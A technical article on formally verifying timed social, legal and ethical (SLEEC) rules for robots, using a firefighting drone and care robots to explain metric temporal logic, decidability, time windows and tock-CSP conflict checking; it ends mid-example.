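# Formal verification of timed social, legal and ethical requirements for robots

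## What normative requirements for robots are, and four ways to check them

A normative requirement limits a robot's behaviour for social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural reasons. For example, a firefighting drone that starts its camera while a person is nearby must sound an alarm within two seconds. The alarm is there to tell people that a machine is filming them, not to help put out the fire. The limit is two seconds because a later warning could come after the recording had already intruded on their privacy. *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) uses this drone and its rules as a running example.

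Formal verification uses mathematical methods to prove that a system meets its specification, or to find a behaviour that does not. Engineers of many other systems rely on testing and simulation alone. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) argued that these are not enough for autonomous robots, which depend on complicated decision-making software and increasingly work where mistakes endanger people. Most research on normative requirements writes them as SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules. A SLEEC rule has the form "when trigger then response", often with a time window and exceptions. As *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains, these rules specify how the robot responds to particular conditions it meets while pursuing its goals, without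 changing the goals themselves.

### Where the rules come from

Laws and codes of ethics are written in terms of privacy, dignity and autonomy, which a drone's sensors can't measure. Someone has to turn each principle into a specific requirement, such as a two-second time limit. Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024) point out in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* that the people who do this are mostly ethicists, lawyers and social scientists, who differ in expertise and priorities.

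Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, set out a five-stage method and apply it to a robot that helps people dress at home. The stakeholders begin by listing principles. The paper starts with the moral philosopher W. D. Ross's unranked list (fidelity, reparation, gratitude, non-maleficence, benevolence, self-improvement and justice), and the stakeholders add principles from law, professional codes and the customs of the people concerned. They then look for a proxy, a concrete stand-in for a principle, and connect it to a capability of the robot. For example, following the user's instructions is a proxy for respecting autonomy. Since this robot can recognise speech and move the curtains, the stakeholders can write a preliminary rule that the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to.

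The third stage is a search for other principles that the preliminary rule might harm. Open curtains expose a user who is undressed, so autonomy now conflicts with privacy. Townsend and colleagues have the stakeholders judge which principle matters most in this setting, rather than rank the principles once for all settings. The judgement becomes an exception to the rule: if the user is undressed, the robot leaves the curtains closed and explains why. The last stage checks the amended rule in the same way. A refusal might upset the user badly, so the stakeholders add another exception, under which the robot opens the curtains if the user is highly distressed. The process repeats until another round would add no confidence.

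As a result, the robot opens the curtains for a user who is undressed and very distressed. Another group of stakeholders could reasonably have decided the opposite, and no formal check would have flagged that decision, because formal checks take the rules as given. Townsend and colleagues call the method a proof of concept. They expect some disagreements to remain after it is applied, and they accept that nobody can be sure of having found every exception. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), a logical analysis of rules from this method, also states that an ethical review of the entire system remains essential.

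Elicitation is one step in a longer process proposed in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026). Developers first list what the robot can sense and do. Stakeholders then elicit the rules, analysts check them for faults, engineers build them into the robot, and verification comes last. If a stage fails and returning to earlier stages doesn't fix the problem, the project stops, which Calinescu and colleagues consider a good outcome.

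One example is a care robot for a user with mild cognitive and physical impairments. One of its rules requires it to call emergency support within four minutes when a person is on the floor, unless the person does not assent, in which case it must not call for four minutes. The exception is meant to protect autonomy, but an unconscious person cannot assent, so the rule delays the call when help is most urgent. Applying the ban only if the person is also responsive fixes this, but it requires a new capability. The robot must be able to tell whether someone is responsive, for instance by asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply.

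### The parts of a rule

The usual notation for SLEEC rules is a language that Getir Yaman and colleagues designed with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists. These experts preferred its chains of "unless" clauses to the "if-then-else" of ordinary programming because they found rules with several exceptions easier to read that way.

A specification first declares the events and measures that its rules will use. An *event* happens at an instant and can be caused by the robot or its surroundings. For the drone, `CameraStart` comes from a human teleoperator, `BatteryCritical` from the battery, and `SoundAlarm` and `GoHome` from the drone itself. A *measure* is a value that the robot can read at any time. For example, `personNearby` is true or false, `temperature` is a number, and `windSpeed` is light, moderate or strong, in that order. Some measures come straight from a sensor,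 while others are inferred, such as a user's distress estimated from heart rate, facial expression and tone of voice. A rule that depends on an inferred measure can be no more reliable than the inference.

With this vocabulary the opening example becomes:

```
when CameraStart and personNearby
then SoundAlarm within 2 seconds
```

The *trigger* is an event, here with a condition on a measure, and the *response* is what must follow. The word "within" sets the time window. Without it the response has no deadline, so a drone that has not sounded its alarm can always do so later. A response can also be a prohibition. Another of the drone's rules forbids `GoHome` for five minutes after `SoundAlarm`, perhaps because the teleoperators are at the home location and the drone should not approach them with its alarm on. A prohibition must have a time window, because otherwise one alarm would permanently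 prevent the drone from flying home.

An `otherwise` clause specifies what the robot must do if it misses a deadline. If the loudspeaker might be broken, the rule writer can add `otherwise GoHome` to the alarm rule, and a drone that stays silent for two seconds must then return to base. This fallback has no deadline unless the writer adds one. Without one, a drone that fails to sound the alarm and then hovers for an hour has not yet broken the rule.

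"Unless" introduces a *defeater*, a clause that cancels the response or replaces it with another. One drone rule has two of them:

```
when CameraStart then SoundAlarm
unless personNearby then GoHome
unless temperature > 35
```

If nobody is nearby and the temperature is mild, the drone sounds the alarm. If a person is nearby, it returns home instead, because sounding a loud alarm next to someone, most likely a firefighter, is antisocial. Above 35 °C, the rule requires nothing. The rationale is that such heat indicates a nearby fire, and that fighting it matters more than the concern about filming a bystander.

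If a person is nearby and the temperature is 40 °C, both conditions hold. The last defeater whose condition holds takes priority, so the drone may keep filming without sounding an alarm or flying home. The formal definition gets this result by testing the conditions from last to first. It checks the temperature, then whether a person is nearby, and applies the basic response only if neither condition holds. Calinescu and colleagues call the one that takes priority the "outermost" true condition, which means the same thing if each new "unless" is pictured as wrapped around everything before it. If the writer swapped the two clauses, the drone would have to fly home in the same situation. The order of the clauses therefore expresses a value judgement, and in the curtain rule it places distress above privacy.

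In the formal definition, the drone reads the measures for the trigger and these defeaters when the trigger occurs. So a person who walks into view one second after the camera starts does not activate the alarm rule. If the stakeholders meant to protect that person too, they need another rule triggered by the person's arrival.

### Timed traces and metric temporal logic

Whether a robot has kept such a rule depends on what happened and when. A *timed trace* records both. It is a sequence of positions, numbered from 0, and each position *i* has a time *t*ᵢ, the events that happen at that time and the values of the measures. Times never decrease along the trace. Here is a short one for the drone, in seconds:

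| Position | Time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | `CameraStart`, with `personNearby` true |
| 1 | 1.4 | `SoundAlarm` |
| 2 | 200 | `GoHome` |

The alarm came 1.4 seconds after the camera started, so the drone obeyed the alarm rule. It broke the five-minute ban by flying home 198.6 seconds after the alarm. Getir Yaman and colleagues use a variant in which time advances in whole steps. Their traces contain a special event, `tock`, for each unit of time that passes, so they measure a delay by counting tocks.

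Metric temporal logic (MTL) is a standard language for stating properties of timed traces. Its basic statements are about a single position, for example that `SoundAlarm` happens there or that `personNearby` is true there. "And", "or", "not" and "implies" combine them in the ordinary way. The temporal operators look ahead from a position *i*, and the interval [*a*, *b*] says how far:

- **eventually[*a*, *b*] φ** holds at *i* if φ holds at some position *j* ≥ *i* with *a* ≤ *t*ⱼ − *t*ᵢ ≤ *b*.
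- **always[*a*, *b*] φ** holds at *i* if φ holds at every position *j* ≥ *i* with *a* ≤ *t*ⱼ − *t*ᵢ ≤ *b*. Without an interval, "always φ" covers position *i* and everything after it.
- **φ until[*a*, *b*] ψ** holds at *i* if ψ holds at some position *j* ≥ *i* with *a* ≤ *t*ⱼ − *t*ᵢ ≤ *b*, and φ holds at every position from *i* up to, but not including, *j*.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at position 0. "Until" is the basic operator, and the other two are defined from it. "Eventually φ" means "true until φ", and "always φ" means that "eventually not φ" is false. The interval stays the same in each definition.

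The deadline in the alarm rule translates to

always ((CameraStart and personNearby) implies eventually[0, 2] SoundAlarm)

and the five-minute prohibition to

always (SoundAlarm implies always[0, 300] not GoHome).

The outer "always" applies the rule each time its trigger occurs, and the inner operator sets the time window. "Until" can express a stricter requirement. With an extra event `SendFootage`, the formula "not SendFootage until[0, 2] SoundAlarm" on the right of the first implication would require the alarm within two seconds and forbid the drone from sending footage before then. Defeaters need no operator of their own, because a translator can turn a chain of "unless" clauses into separate cases, one for each relevant combination of conditions.

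Translation requires small decisions that the English leaves open, such as whether the drone may go home exactly 300 seconds after the alarm. The closed interval above forbids this. Getir Yaman and colleagues define the ban as a wait of 300 tocks, after which `GoHome` is available again, so their definition allows it. A faithful translation would therefore leave the end point out of the interval.

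Getir Yaman and colleagues defined the rules in tock-CSP, a process algebra (a notation for programs that interact through shared events), rather than in MTL. They reasoned that temporal logics would readily support checking a robot against its rules but not checking the rules against each other. That seems too pessimistic as a general claim. Rules in MTL can be checked against each other by testing whether some timed trace satisfies all of them, although whether a computer can always find the answer depends on the time windows and on how one models time.

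### Four questions about the same rules

Suppose the stakeholders add a third rule, for safety, to the alarm rule and the five-minute ban: when `BatteryCritical`, then `GoHome` within one minute. One might ask four questions about these rules, and answering each one requires different information.

| Question | Name of the property or tool | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Can the rules all hold together? | consistency | the rules alone |
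| Can the robot keep them whatever happens around it? | realisability | the rules, and a division of events and measures into those the robot controls and those it does not |
| Does this design keep them? | conformance | the rules and a model of the design |
| Is this run keeping them? | monitoring | the rules and a live trace |

The weakest version of consistency requires only that some trace satisfies every rule. This check is nearly useless for SLEEC rules because each one begins with "when", so a trace in which no trigger occurs satisfies them all. Useful versions check what can happen after the triggers occur. Suppose the camera starts near a person at 0 seconds, the alarm sounds at 1 second and the battery becomes critical at 10 seconds. No rule has been broken yet, but the drone must now go home by second 70 and must not go home before second 301. A history like this is a *situational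 conflict*, meaning that some rule will be broken whatever happens next.

The care robot's original rules have the same kind of fault. If a fallen person refuses help, the robot may not call emergency support for four minutes, but if a smoke alarm goes off just after the fall, it must call within two minutes. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute, which lets the robot wait it out and still call in time. An analyst can also look for faults other than conflict in the rules alone. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), which presents a tool for this kind of analysis, lists redundant rules, rules too weak to prevent some undesirable behaviour, and overly restrictive rules.

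Realisability takes into account which events the drone controls. It controls `SoundAlarm` and `GoHome`, while the rest depend on the teleoperator, the battery and passers-by. Without the alarm rule, the five-minute ban and the battery rule still have a situational conflict, since the drone might sound its alarm for no reason just before the battery runs low. But the drone can avoid this by never sounding the alarm, so the two rules are realisable. Adding the alarm rule back makes the rules unrealisable, because the drone can no longer always stay silent. If the teleoperator starts the camera near a person, the drone has to sound the alarm within two seconds. If the battery then becomes critical a few seconds later, the drone will break a rule, and no choice it made could have prevented that.

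An "unless" clause based on the battery level would not fully fix the ban, because the drone would check the level when the alarm sounds, and the battery might not be critical yet. An assumption about the surroundings would help. If the designers can guarantee that the battery never becomes critical within five minutes of an alarm, the drone has a winning strategy, which is to sound the alarm at once when the camera starts near a person and to go home at once when the battery becomes critical. That guarantee must hold for the actual batteries.

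A conformance check tests whether a particular design follows the rules, since a design can break even a realisable set of rules. For example, if the drone's software looks for new camera events only once every three seconds, some alarms will come too late. The check covers every behaviour of the model and, if it finds a violation, returns a trace that shows it. Calinescu and colleagues illustrate this with a candidate design for the care robot, whose engineers had mistakenly let the robot finish its current task before responding to an emergency. In the trace, the robot is fetching ingredients when a person falls. It takes three minutes to abandon the errand and another two to call for support, so it misses the four-minute deadline.

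If a design follows every rule whatever its surroundings do, the rules are realisable, because the design is itself a strategy for following them. This holds only if the model includes everything the surroundings can do. A drone model in which the battery never runs low could pass the check for all three rules, but that would be little evidence of how a real drone would behave.

Monitoring does not require a model. A *monitor* is a program that reads the trace of the running robot and reports whether the robot has kept each rule, broken it, or done neither yet. If the camera starts near a person and no alarm has sounded after one second, the alarm rule is undecided. If there is still no alarm after two seconds, the rule is broken. After an alarm, the monitor can report a violation of the five-minute ban as soon as it happens, but it can report that the drone kept the ban only once the full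 five minutes have passed. The verdicts apply only to this run and depend on what the robot perceives. If the vision software overlooks a bystander, `personNearby` is false in the trace and the monitor reports no violation.

A monitor only reports, while an *enforcer* changes the robot's actions so that the rules hold. For instance, it can sound the alarm itself just before the two seconds run out, or block a flight home during the ban. *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) proposes an approach of this kind, also with firefighting drones as the example, that allows people to add or remove rules as requirements change. The earlier checks are still necessary because rules can conflict. When the battery becomes critical seconds after an alarm, an enforcer can send the drone home or keep it in the air, and either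 action breaks one of the three rules.

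## What a time window adds to a rule

The curtain rule in the previous section requires a dressing robot to open the curtains when its user asks, but it doesn't set a time. Stakeholders could add the timing in several ways. Their choice determines which runs of the robot break the rule and how long someone has to watch a run to know whether it does. It also affects whether a computer can check the rule together with other rules.

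### One rule in four versions

The event `OpenCurtainRequest` is the user's request, and `OpenCurtain` is the robot's response. Without exceptions, each version below has the form "always (OpenCurtainRequest implies ...)", with times in minutes after the request.

| Version | What must follow a request | When a trace can first break it | When the robot has kept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| eventual | eventually OpenCurtain | never | when the curtains open |
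| deadline | eventually[0, 30] OpenCurtain | when minute 30 passes with no opening | when the curtains open |
| exact | eventually[30, 30] OpenCurtain | when minute 30 passes with no opening at that instant | when the curtains open at minute 30 |
| ban | always[0, 30] not OpenCurtain | when the curtains open too early | when minute 30 has passed |

If the user asks at 9:00 and the robot opens the curtains at 9:10, the robot satisfies the eventual version, meets the deadline and breaks the ban. The exact version is still undecided, because an early opening neither satisfies nor breaks it. To satisfy it, the robot must produce another `OpenCurtain` event at 9:30, presumably after closing the curtains again, which hardly anyone would intend. A rule writer who wants the curtains to stay closed until 9:30 and then open has to combine the exact version with a ban that excludes minute 30. The ban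 in the table uses a closed interval, which includes minute 30, so it contradicts the exact version as soon as the user asks.

If a rule says only that a robot must eventually do a job, no finite trace can violate it as long as the run may continue. The robot could therefore put the job off all day without committing a detectable violation.

The answer is different if the trace is the whole run, for example because someone has switched the robot off for good. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) uses both readings of a finite trace. In one example, the trace contains only a request. It violates the deadline if it is a complete run, but not if it is the start of a longer one, because the thirty minutes have only begun. A complete run can violate the eventual version in the same way.

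The table covers a single request. The full rule starts with "always", so no unfinished run can show that the robot will never break it, because the user might ask again.

### The horizon

The *horizon* of a bounded rule is the longest time after a trigger that one must observe before one can judge the rule for that trigger. It follows from the formula for the response, working from the inside out:

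- A single event or measure has horizon 0, and "not" changes nothing.
- "And", "or" and "implies" take the larger horizon of their two parts.
- "Eventually[*a*, *b*]" and "always[*a*, *b*]" add *b* to the horizon of what they contain, and "until[*a*, *b*]" adds *b* to the larger horizon of its two parts.

The deadline, the exact version and the ban therefore all have a horizon of 30 minutes, while the eventual version has no finite horizon. The horizon is a worst case, since a robot that opens the curtains after ten minutes has already settled the deadline for that request.

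For a rule with a fallback, one has to know when the fallback's time starts. Take the drone rule "sound the alarm within 2 seconds, otherwise return home within 60 seconds". Feng and colleagues start the fallback at the moment the drone misses the first deadline. If the camera starts at second 0 and no alarm has sounded by second 2, the drone has until second 62 to go home. In MTL the response is

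eventually[0, 2] SoundAlarm or eventually[2, 62] GoHome,

which has a horizon of 62 seconds. If the fallback's time ran from the camera start instead, the horizon would be 60. The definition also has a less obvious consequence. A silent drone that turns for home at second 1 has not satisfied the fallback, because that event came before the fallback applied.

Their definition also requires the trace to have a position exactly at second 2, even if nothing happens then. Without that position, the trace contains no moment at which the drone missed the first deadline, so the fallback never starts. Someone who records only the times of events would have to add such positions. The length of a window can also depend on a measure that the robot reads at the trigger. For example, the deadline could be shorter for a distressed user. Finding the horizon of such a rule requires knowing the largest value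 the measure can take.

Each rule has its own horizon, but one rule can trigger another. The drone's alarm may come two seconds after the camera starts, and the ban on flying home then lasts five minutes. Starting the camera therefore restricts the drone for up to 302 seconds, although neither rule has a horizon above 300 seconds. An analyst looking for conflicts has to trace the whole sequence of triggered rules.

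### Which windows a computer can handle

One can check whether rules can hold together by joining them into one formula, adding the requirement that some trigger occurs, and asking whether any timed trace satisfies the result. This last question is the *satisfiability* problem, which is *decidable* if some algorithm always finishes with the right answer. For MTL, decidability depends on the windows and on how one models time. Time can be *discrete*, with events only at whole steps such as seconds, or *dense*, with another moment always between any two.

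| Time and traces | Windows allowed | Is satisfiability decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| dense, infinite | any | no |
| dense, finite | any | yes, but at an enormous cost |
| dense, finite or infinite | any except single points | yes, in exponential space |
| dense, finite or infinite | only those that start at 0 or never end | yes, in polynomial space |
| discrete, infinite | any | yes, in exponential space |

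"Exponential space" means that the memory an algorithm needs can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. The third row describes metric interval temporal logic (MITL), which is MTL without single-point windows. *MIGHTYPPL* (Ho, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) credits the result that MITL is decidable to a 1996 paper by Alur, Feder and Henzinger. It credits the finite-trace result, which covers only operators that look forward in time, to Ouaknine and Worrell, who first published it in 2005.

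MTL is decidable over finite traces, but this is of little practical help to someone with a large set of rules. *Satisfiability Checking of Multi-Variable TPTL with Unilateral Intervals is PSPACE-complete* (Krishna, Madnani and colleagues, 2023) describes the complexity in this finite case as non-primitive recursive for a slightly richer logic that contains MTL. Running time of this kind eventually outgrows even a tower of exponentials as high as the formula is long.

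A bounded window has a finite end, and a non-punctual window contains more than one point. The window [0, 30] is both, [30, 30] is only bounded, and [30, ∞) is only non-punctual. In dense time, punctual windows cause undecidability. Giving every response a finite deadline doesn't remove the undecidability if some of those deadlines are exact, because the "always" at the front of each rule still covers an infinite trace.

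In an ordinary SLEEC rule, a window such as "within 30 minutes" always starts at the trigger, so rules with fixed windows and no fallback belong in the polynomial-space row. A fallback adds a window such as [2, 62], which starts later but is still wide.

### Why exact windows are so powerful

Furia and Spoletini (2013), in *Bounded Variability of Metric Temporal Logic*, explain how an MTL formula can describe the run of a computer program, using a technique that Alur and Henzinger introduced. The program has a few whole-number counters and can add one to a counter, subtract one, jump to another instruction if a counter is not zero, and halt. Even for programs this simple, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the program halts.

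The trace of a robot with one signal light per counter can represent a run of a program, with each minute standing for one step. An event at the start of the minute marks the current instruction, and the number of times a light flashes during the minute is its counter's value. To carry a value over to the next step, the formula requires a flash exactly one minute after each flash, and requires every flash in the next minute to have one exactly one minute before it. To add one, it requires a single extra flash after the last copied one. Because time is dense, there is always room for another flash, so one minute can store any number, however large.

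If the formula also requires the program to eventually reach its halt instruction, it is satisfiable exactly when the program can halt. An algorithm that decides satisfiability would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. If the copy could come anywhere between one and two minutes later, the construction would fail, because one flash could serve as the copy of several earlier ones and the count would be lost.

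Furia and Spoletini give this construction for a version of MTL that evaluates formulas at every instant. Formulas that apply only at the positions of a trace, as in the previous section, need operators that refer to the past to rule out flashes without an earlier partner. In either case, undecidability means that no algorithm works for every formula, but a few robot rules with one exact window may still be easy to check.

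The construction also depends on fitting an unlimited number of events into a minute, which no real robot can do. If at most *v* events can happen in any *V* units of time, for some fixed *v* and *V*, satisfiability over dense time becomes decidable in exponential space, even with exact windows. Furia and Spoletini prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether a formula implies such a limit, so it makes more sense to take the limit from the robot's hardware than from the rules, for example from the rate at which the software reads its sensors.

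### The price of a narrow window

Excluding windows that are single points in time makes the problem decidable, but narrow windows still take a lot of computation. One way to check a formula is to translate it into timed automata, which are finite-state machines with clocks that they can reset and compare with constants. The clocks measure the time since each unanswered trigger.

With a wide window, one response can satisfy several triggers. Suppose requests arrive at minutes 0 and 5, and each needs an opening 10 to 20 minutes later. One opening between minutes 15 and 20 satisfies both, so the automaton can track them together. With an exact window, each request needs its own opening. The automaton would then have to store every request time separately, which takes the unlimited memory that the counter program relies on.

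For a window from *l* to *u*, Ho and colleagues' construction needs at most 2*n* clocks, where *n* is *u*/(*u* − *l*) rounded down, plus 2. The drone's fallback window, from second 2 to second 62, needs at most 6 clocks. A response 20 to 30 minutes after the request needs up to 10, and one 29 to 30 minutes after it needs up to 64. If the window is only the last second before minute 30, the limit rises to 3,604. The formula is undefined for a single point in time, because *u* − *l* is then zero.

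An older method has the same weakness. In *Deciding the Satisfiability of MITL Specifications*, Bersani, Rossi and San Pietro (2013) use 2⌈*b*/(*b* − *a*)⌉ auxiliary clocks for a window from *a* to *b*. The window from 20 to 30 minutes therefore needs 6 clocks, and the one from 29 to 30 needs 60. To their knowledge, their prototype was the first implemented decision procedure for MITL.

A robot cannot act at an exact mathematical instant, so a rule writer considering "exactly at 30 minutes" should ask how much error is acceptable. A window such as "between 29 and 31 minutes" describes what the robot can do more accurately and is easier to check.

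### Discrete time and unrolling

In discrete time a bounded window covers a finite number of steps, so a tool can replace it with a list of those steps. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (Melani, Bartocci and Chiari, 2025) gives the example of a requirement that at steps 2 and 3 a signal must reach 80 either immediately or one step later. This means that the signal must reach 80 at step 2 or 3, and also at step 3 or 4. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which looks for solutions to logical conditions that involve numbers, can work directly on the requirement in this form.

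Unrolling a deadline into a list of time steps can make a rule very long. A window of 0 to 30 minutes has 31 possible response times in one-minute steps, 1,801 in one-second steps and 18,001 in steps of a tenth of a second. If requests can come at any second of an hour-long run, the unrolled deadline has 3,601 conditions with 1,801 alternatives each, or about 6.5 million entries. One short deadline can cause this growth for all the rules in a set. The curtain rule could use one-minute steps on its own, but if the same set includes an alarm rule with a two-second deadline, the tool must use steps of two seconds or less for both.

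The number 1,800 takes only four digits to write, so a short formula can expand into a very long one. Furia and Spoletini attribute the exponential space required in the discrete case essentially to this difference in length.

A coarser time step shortens the list but can change the verdict. If the software rounds times to the nearest second, an alarm 2.4 seconds after the camera start appears to meet a two-second deadline. Dense time avoids choosing a step, but exact windows then become a problem. SLEEC tools use discrete time. Getir Yaman and colleagues count tocks, and Feng and colleagues give each position a whole-number time.

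### What solvers from 2025 can do

Ho and colleagues built a tool, MightyPPL, that decides whether an MITL formula is satisfiable in dense time. It also handles operators that refer to the past and requirements that several events occur in a given order within a time window. They ran it on a desktop computer with a limit of 300 seconds per formula and compared several search programs on its output.

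Four formulas came from specifications for robot missions. One required a robot to visit seven locations in order within 2 time units. Another combined a timed visit to three places with restrictions that made the visit impossible, which is the same kind of fault as a conflict between a robot's rules. Checking each formula took between 0.007 and 0.164 seconds with every search program used. These formulas are small, so the times suggest that a few timed rules can be checked quickly, but they provide little evidence about a specification with dozens.

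Nine of ten formulas adapted from a solver competition each took at most about 17 seconds in the best configuration. The tenth, the only one that no trace satisfies, ran out of time in every configuration. This is worrying for consistency checking, because a tool has to rule out every trace to prove that rules conflict, while one example is enough to show that they can hold together. But six other unsatisfiable formulas, which test whether parts of a requirement are redundant or pointless, each took less than half a second over finite traces. Over infinite traces, one of them needed about 15 seconds even in the best configuration.

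Changing a rule's time window can make the rule much slower to check. The clearest evidence comes from a test on a model of Fischer's protocol, in which several processes take turns using a shared resource. One property requires a process that starts using the resource to have asked for it within the last 10 time units. With two processes, MightyPPL and its search program found a violation in 0.033 seconds. When the request had to be between 5 and 10 units old, the same check took 77.6 seconds, and with three processes it timed out. The model's size also matters, since the first property took 30.1 seconds to check with four processes.

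Melani and colleagues work in discrete time with signal temporal logic (STL), which resembles MTL but can also state conditions on numerical signals. They require every operator, including the outermost "always", to have a finite window, so the whole specification has a finite horizon, such as the duration of a drone's mission. This limit suits the firefighting drone better than a care robot that may run for months.

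One paper opens with two requirements from a railway system that each look reasonable alone, but no sequence of angles can satisfy both. Under the first, at every step from 3 to 50, an angle must reach 80 at some point 5 to 20 steps later. Under the second, whenever the angle is at least 80 between steps 10 and 60, it must stay below 60 from 20 to 40 steps later. Applied at step 5, the first requirement makes the angle reach 80 at some step *u* between 10 and 25. The second then requires it to stay below 60 from step *u* + 20 to *u* + 40, but the first, applied at step *u* + 15, requires it to reach 80 between steps *u* + 20 and *u* + 35.

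To find such contradictions, Melani and colleagues build a *tableau*, a tree that splits each requirement into what must hold now and what must hold later. A branch ends when its conditions contradict each other. When the same conditions apply for many steps in a row, as in a thirty-minute ban with no other events, the method jumps ahead instead of repeating the check at each step. They report that a Python prototype was faster in many cases than SMT and first-order logic encodings, on benchmarks that included requirements from an industrial partner.

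### When the window is missing

Researchers have interpreted SLEEC rules that give no time window for a response as requiring it either eventually or at once. Getir Yaman and colleagues, who define the rules in the process algebra tock-CSP, give such a response no deadline. In the notation of Feng and colleagues, a missing time limit means zero, so the response must occur at the same instant as the trigger.

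One of Feng and colleagues' examples depends on this convention. When the user asks for open curtains and is not underdressed, one rule, which has no time window, requires the robot to signal that it will open them. A second rule requires it to open them within 20 minutes of the signal. Feng and colleagues conclude that a third rule, which requires it to open them within 30 minutes of the request, is redundant. That is correct if the robot must signal at once, because it then has to open the curtains within 20 minutes of the request. If the signal had no deadline, the robot could signal an hour after the request and follow the first two rules while breaking the third.

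The two readings can also disagree about conflicts. Consider these rules:

```
when CameraStart then SoundAlarm
when CameraStart then not SoundAlarm within 5 seconds
```

If the missing window means zero, the rules conflict every time the camera starts, but if it means no deadline, the drone can obey both rules by sounding the alarm after six seconds. The difference matters because Calinescu and colleagues present the process-algebra method and LEGOS-SLEEC, the tool that implements Feng and colleagues' approach, as complementary ways to check the same specification.

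If a missing time window is read as zero, a required response must be instantaneous, which is the strictest possible requirement. The drone's loudspeaker takes some time to react, so a realistic design would fail the first rule above. The same reading weakens a prohibition, because a ban that lasts zero seconds forbids almost nothing.

Fallbacks also need an explicit time window. Without one, "otherwise return home" could require a drone that has stayed silent to turn for home exactly at second 2, if a missing window means zero, or it could give the drone unlimited time. Adding "within 60 seconds" to the fallback removes the ambiguity and gives the rule the 62-second horizon calculated above.

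## Checking a firefighting drone's rules for conflicts

The formal language that defines the rules determines whether a missing time window means "at once" or "eventually". Getir Yaman and colleagues use the process algebra tock-CSP, and their tool, SLEECVAL, translates SLEEC rules into it automatically. A program can then combine two translated rules and search for situations in which a robot cannot obey both.

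Their running example is the firefighting drone from the first section. It looks for a fire at a warehouse with a thermal camera, finds the exact location with a depth camera, reports it to a human teleoperator, and sprays water until the fire brigade arrives. Getir Yaman and colleagues used the same drone and sample rules in a 2023 preprint of the work. Three of the rules are enough to show how the method works:

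```
Alarm    when CameraStart and personNearby
         then SoundAlarm within 2 seconds
         otherwise GoHome

Ban      when SoundAlarm
         then not GoHome within 5 minutes

Battery  when BatteryCritical and temperature < 25
         then GoHome within 1 minute
```

Unlike the simpler version in the first section, this battery rule applies only below 25 °C. At those temperatures there is probably no fire nearby, so the drone should save itself and continue its work later. Near a fire, it may keep going until its battery runs out.

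### Processes and tocks

CSP stands for communicating sequential processes, a notation that Tony Hoare published in 1978. A *process* describes which events can happen and in what order. For example, `CameraStart → SoundAlarm → Skip` allows the camera to start and then the alarm to sound, then finishes. The *traces* of a process are the sequences of events it allows.

Two processes can run in parallel and *synchronise* on some events, which means that a shared event happens only when both allow it. If they synchronise on `GoHome` and only one allows it, the drone cannot go home. Each process can perform its unshared events alone.

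Tock-CSP adds the event `tock`, which marks the passage of one unit of time, here one second. All processes share it, so time passes for all of them or for none. The translation of the drone's rules needs only a few operators:

| Notation | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Skip | finishes at once |
| e → P | allows event e after any amount of time, then behaves as P |
| P ; Q | behaves as P until P finishes, then as Q |
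| P □ Q | behaves as P or as Q, depending on which event happens first |
| Wait(d) | lets exactly d tocks pass, then finishes |
| d ◀ P | behaves as P, but allows at most d tocks before P's first event |
| P ▵d Q | behaves as P, but switches to Q if P has not finished after d tocks |

### From the alarm rule to a process

Every rule becomes a loop. The process waits for the trigger, handles the response and starts again:

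```
Alarm      = Trigger ; Response ; Alarm

Trigger    = CameraStart → ReadPerson
             □ SoundAlarm → Trigger
             □ GoHome → Trigger

ReadPerson = 0 ◀ (personNearby?p →
                  if p then Skip else Trigger)

Response   = (SoundAlarm → Skip) ▵2 (GoHome → Skip)
```

The last two lines of `Trigger` let the drone sound its alarm or go home before the camera starts, because the rule does not apply yet. When the camera starts, `ReadPerson` reads the measure `personNearby` and stores its value as `p`. The deadline of 0 means no time may pass before the reading. If nobody is nearby, the process goes back to waiting for the trigger. Otherwise, `Trigger` finishes and `Response` begins.

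`Response` allows the alarm to sound during the first two tocks. If it does, the loop restarts. If two tocks pass without the alarm, the timeout operator ▵2 switches to the fallback, and the process waits for `GoHome`. A drone with a broken loudspeaker could therefore produce the trace `CameraStart`, `personNearby.true`, `tock`, `tock`, `GoHome`. The fallback has no time limit because no deadline operator surrounds it.

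Without the "otherwise" clause, the response would be `2 ◀ (SoundAlarm → Skip)`. After two tocks, this process allows no further tock until the alarm sounds. A real drone cannot stop time, so if the model gets stuck here because something else blocks the alarm, every way of continuing would break a rule.

The ban translates to `Wait(300)` after each alarm, and the battery rule to `60 ◀ (GoHome → Skip)` after its trigger.

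### How the checker finds a conflict

To check two rules, SLEECVAL runs their processes in parallel, synchronised on their shared events. A third process supplies the measures, so that both rules are evaluated with the same temperature. If two rules share no events, the tool skips the pair because neither rule can interfere with the other.

It then passes the combined process to FDR, which Cocotec's *FDR manual* describes as a tool for analysing programs in Hoare's notation. FDR explores the states the process can reach and checks for two kinds of fault, both of which count as conflicts. In a *deadlock*, nothing more can happen, including a tock, while in a *timed deadlock*, time can pass but no other event can ever happen.

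The battery rule and the ban share the event `GoHome`, and FDR finds a deadlock. Its counterexample is this history:

| What happens | Battery rule | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| `BatteryCritical`, at 20 °C | go home within 60 tocks | inactive |
| 13 tocks | 47 tocks left | inactive |
| `SoundAlarm` | 47 tocks left | 300 tocks left |
| 47 tocks | no tocks left, so only `GoHome` can happen | 253 tocks left, so only `tock` can happen |

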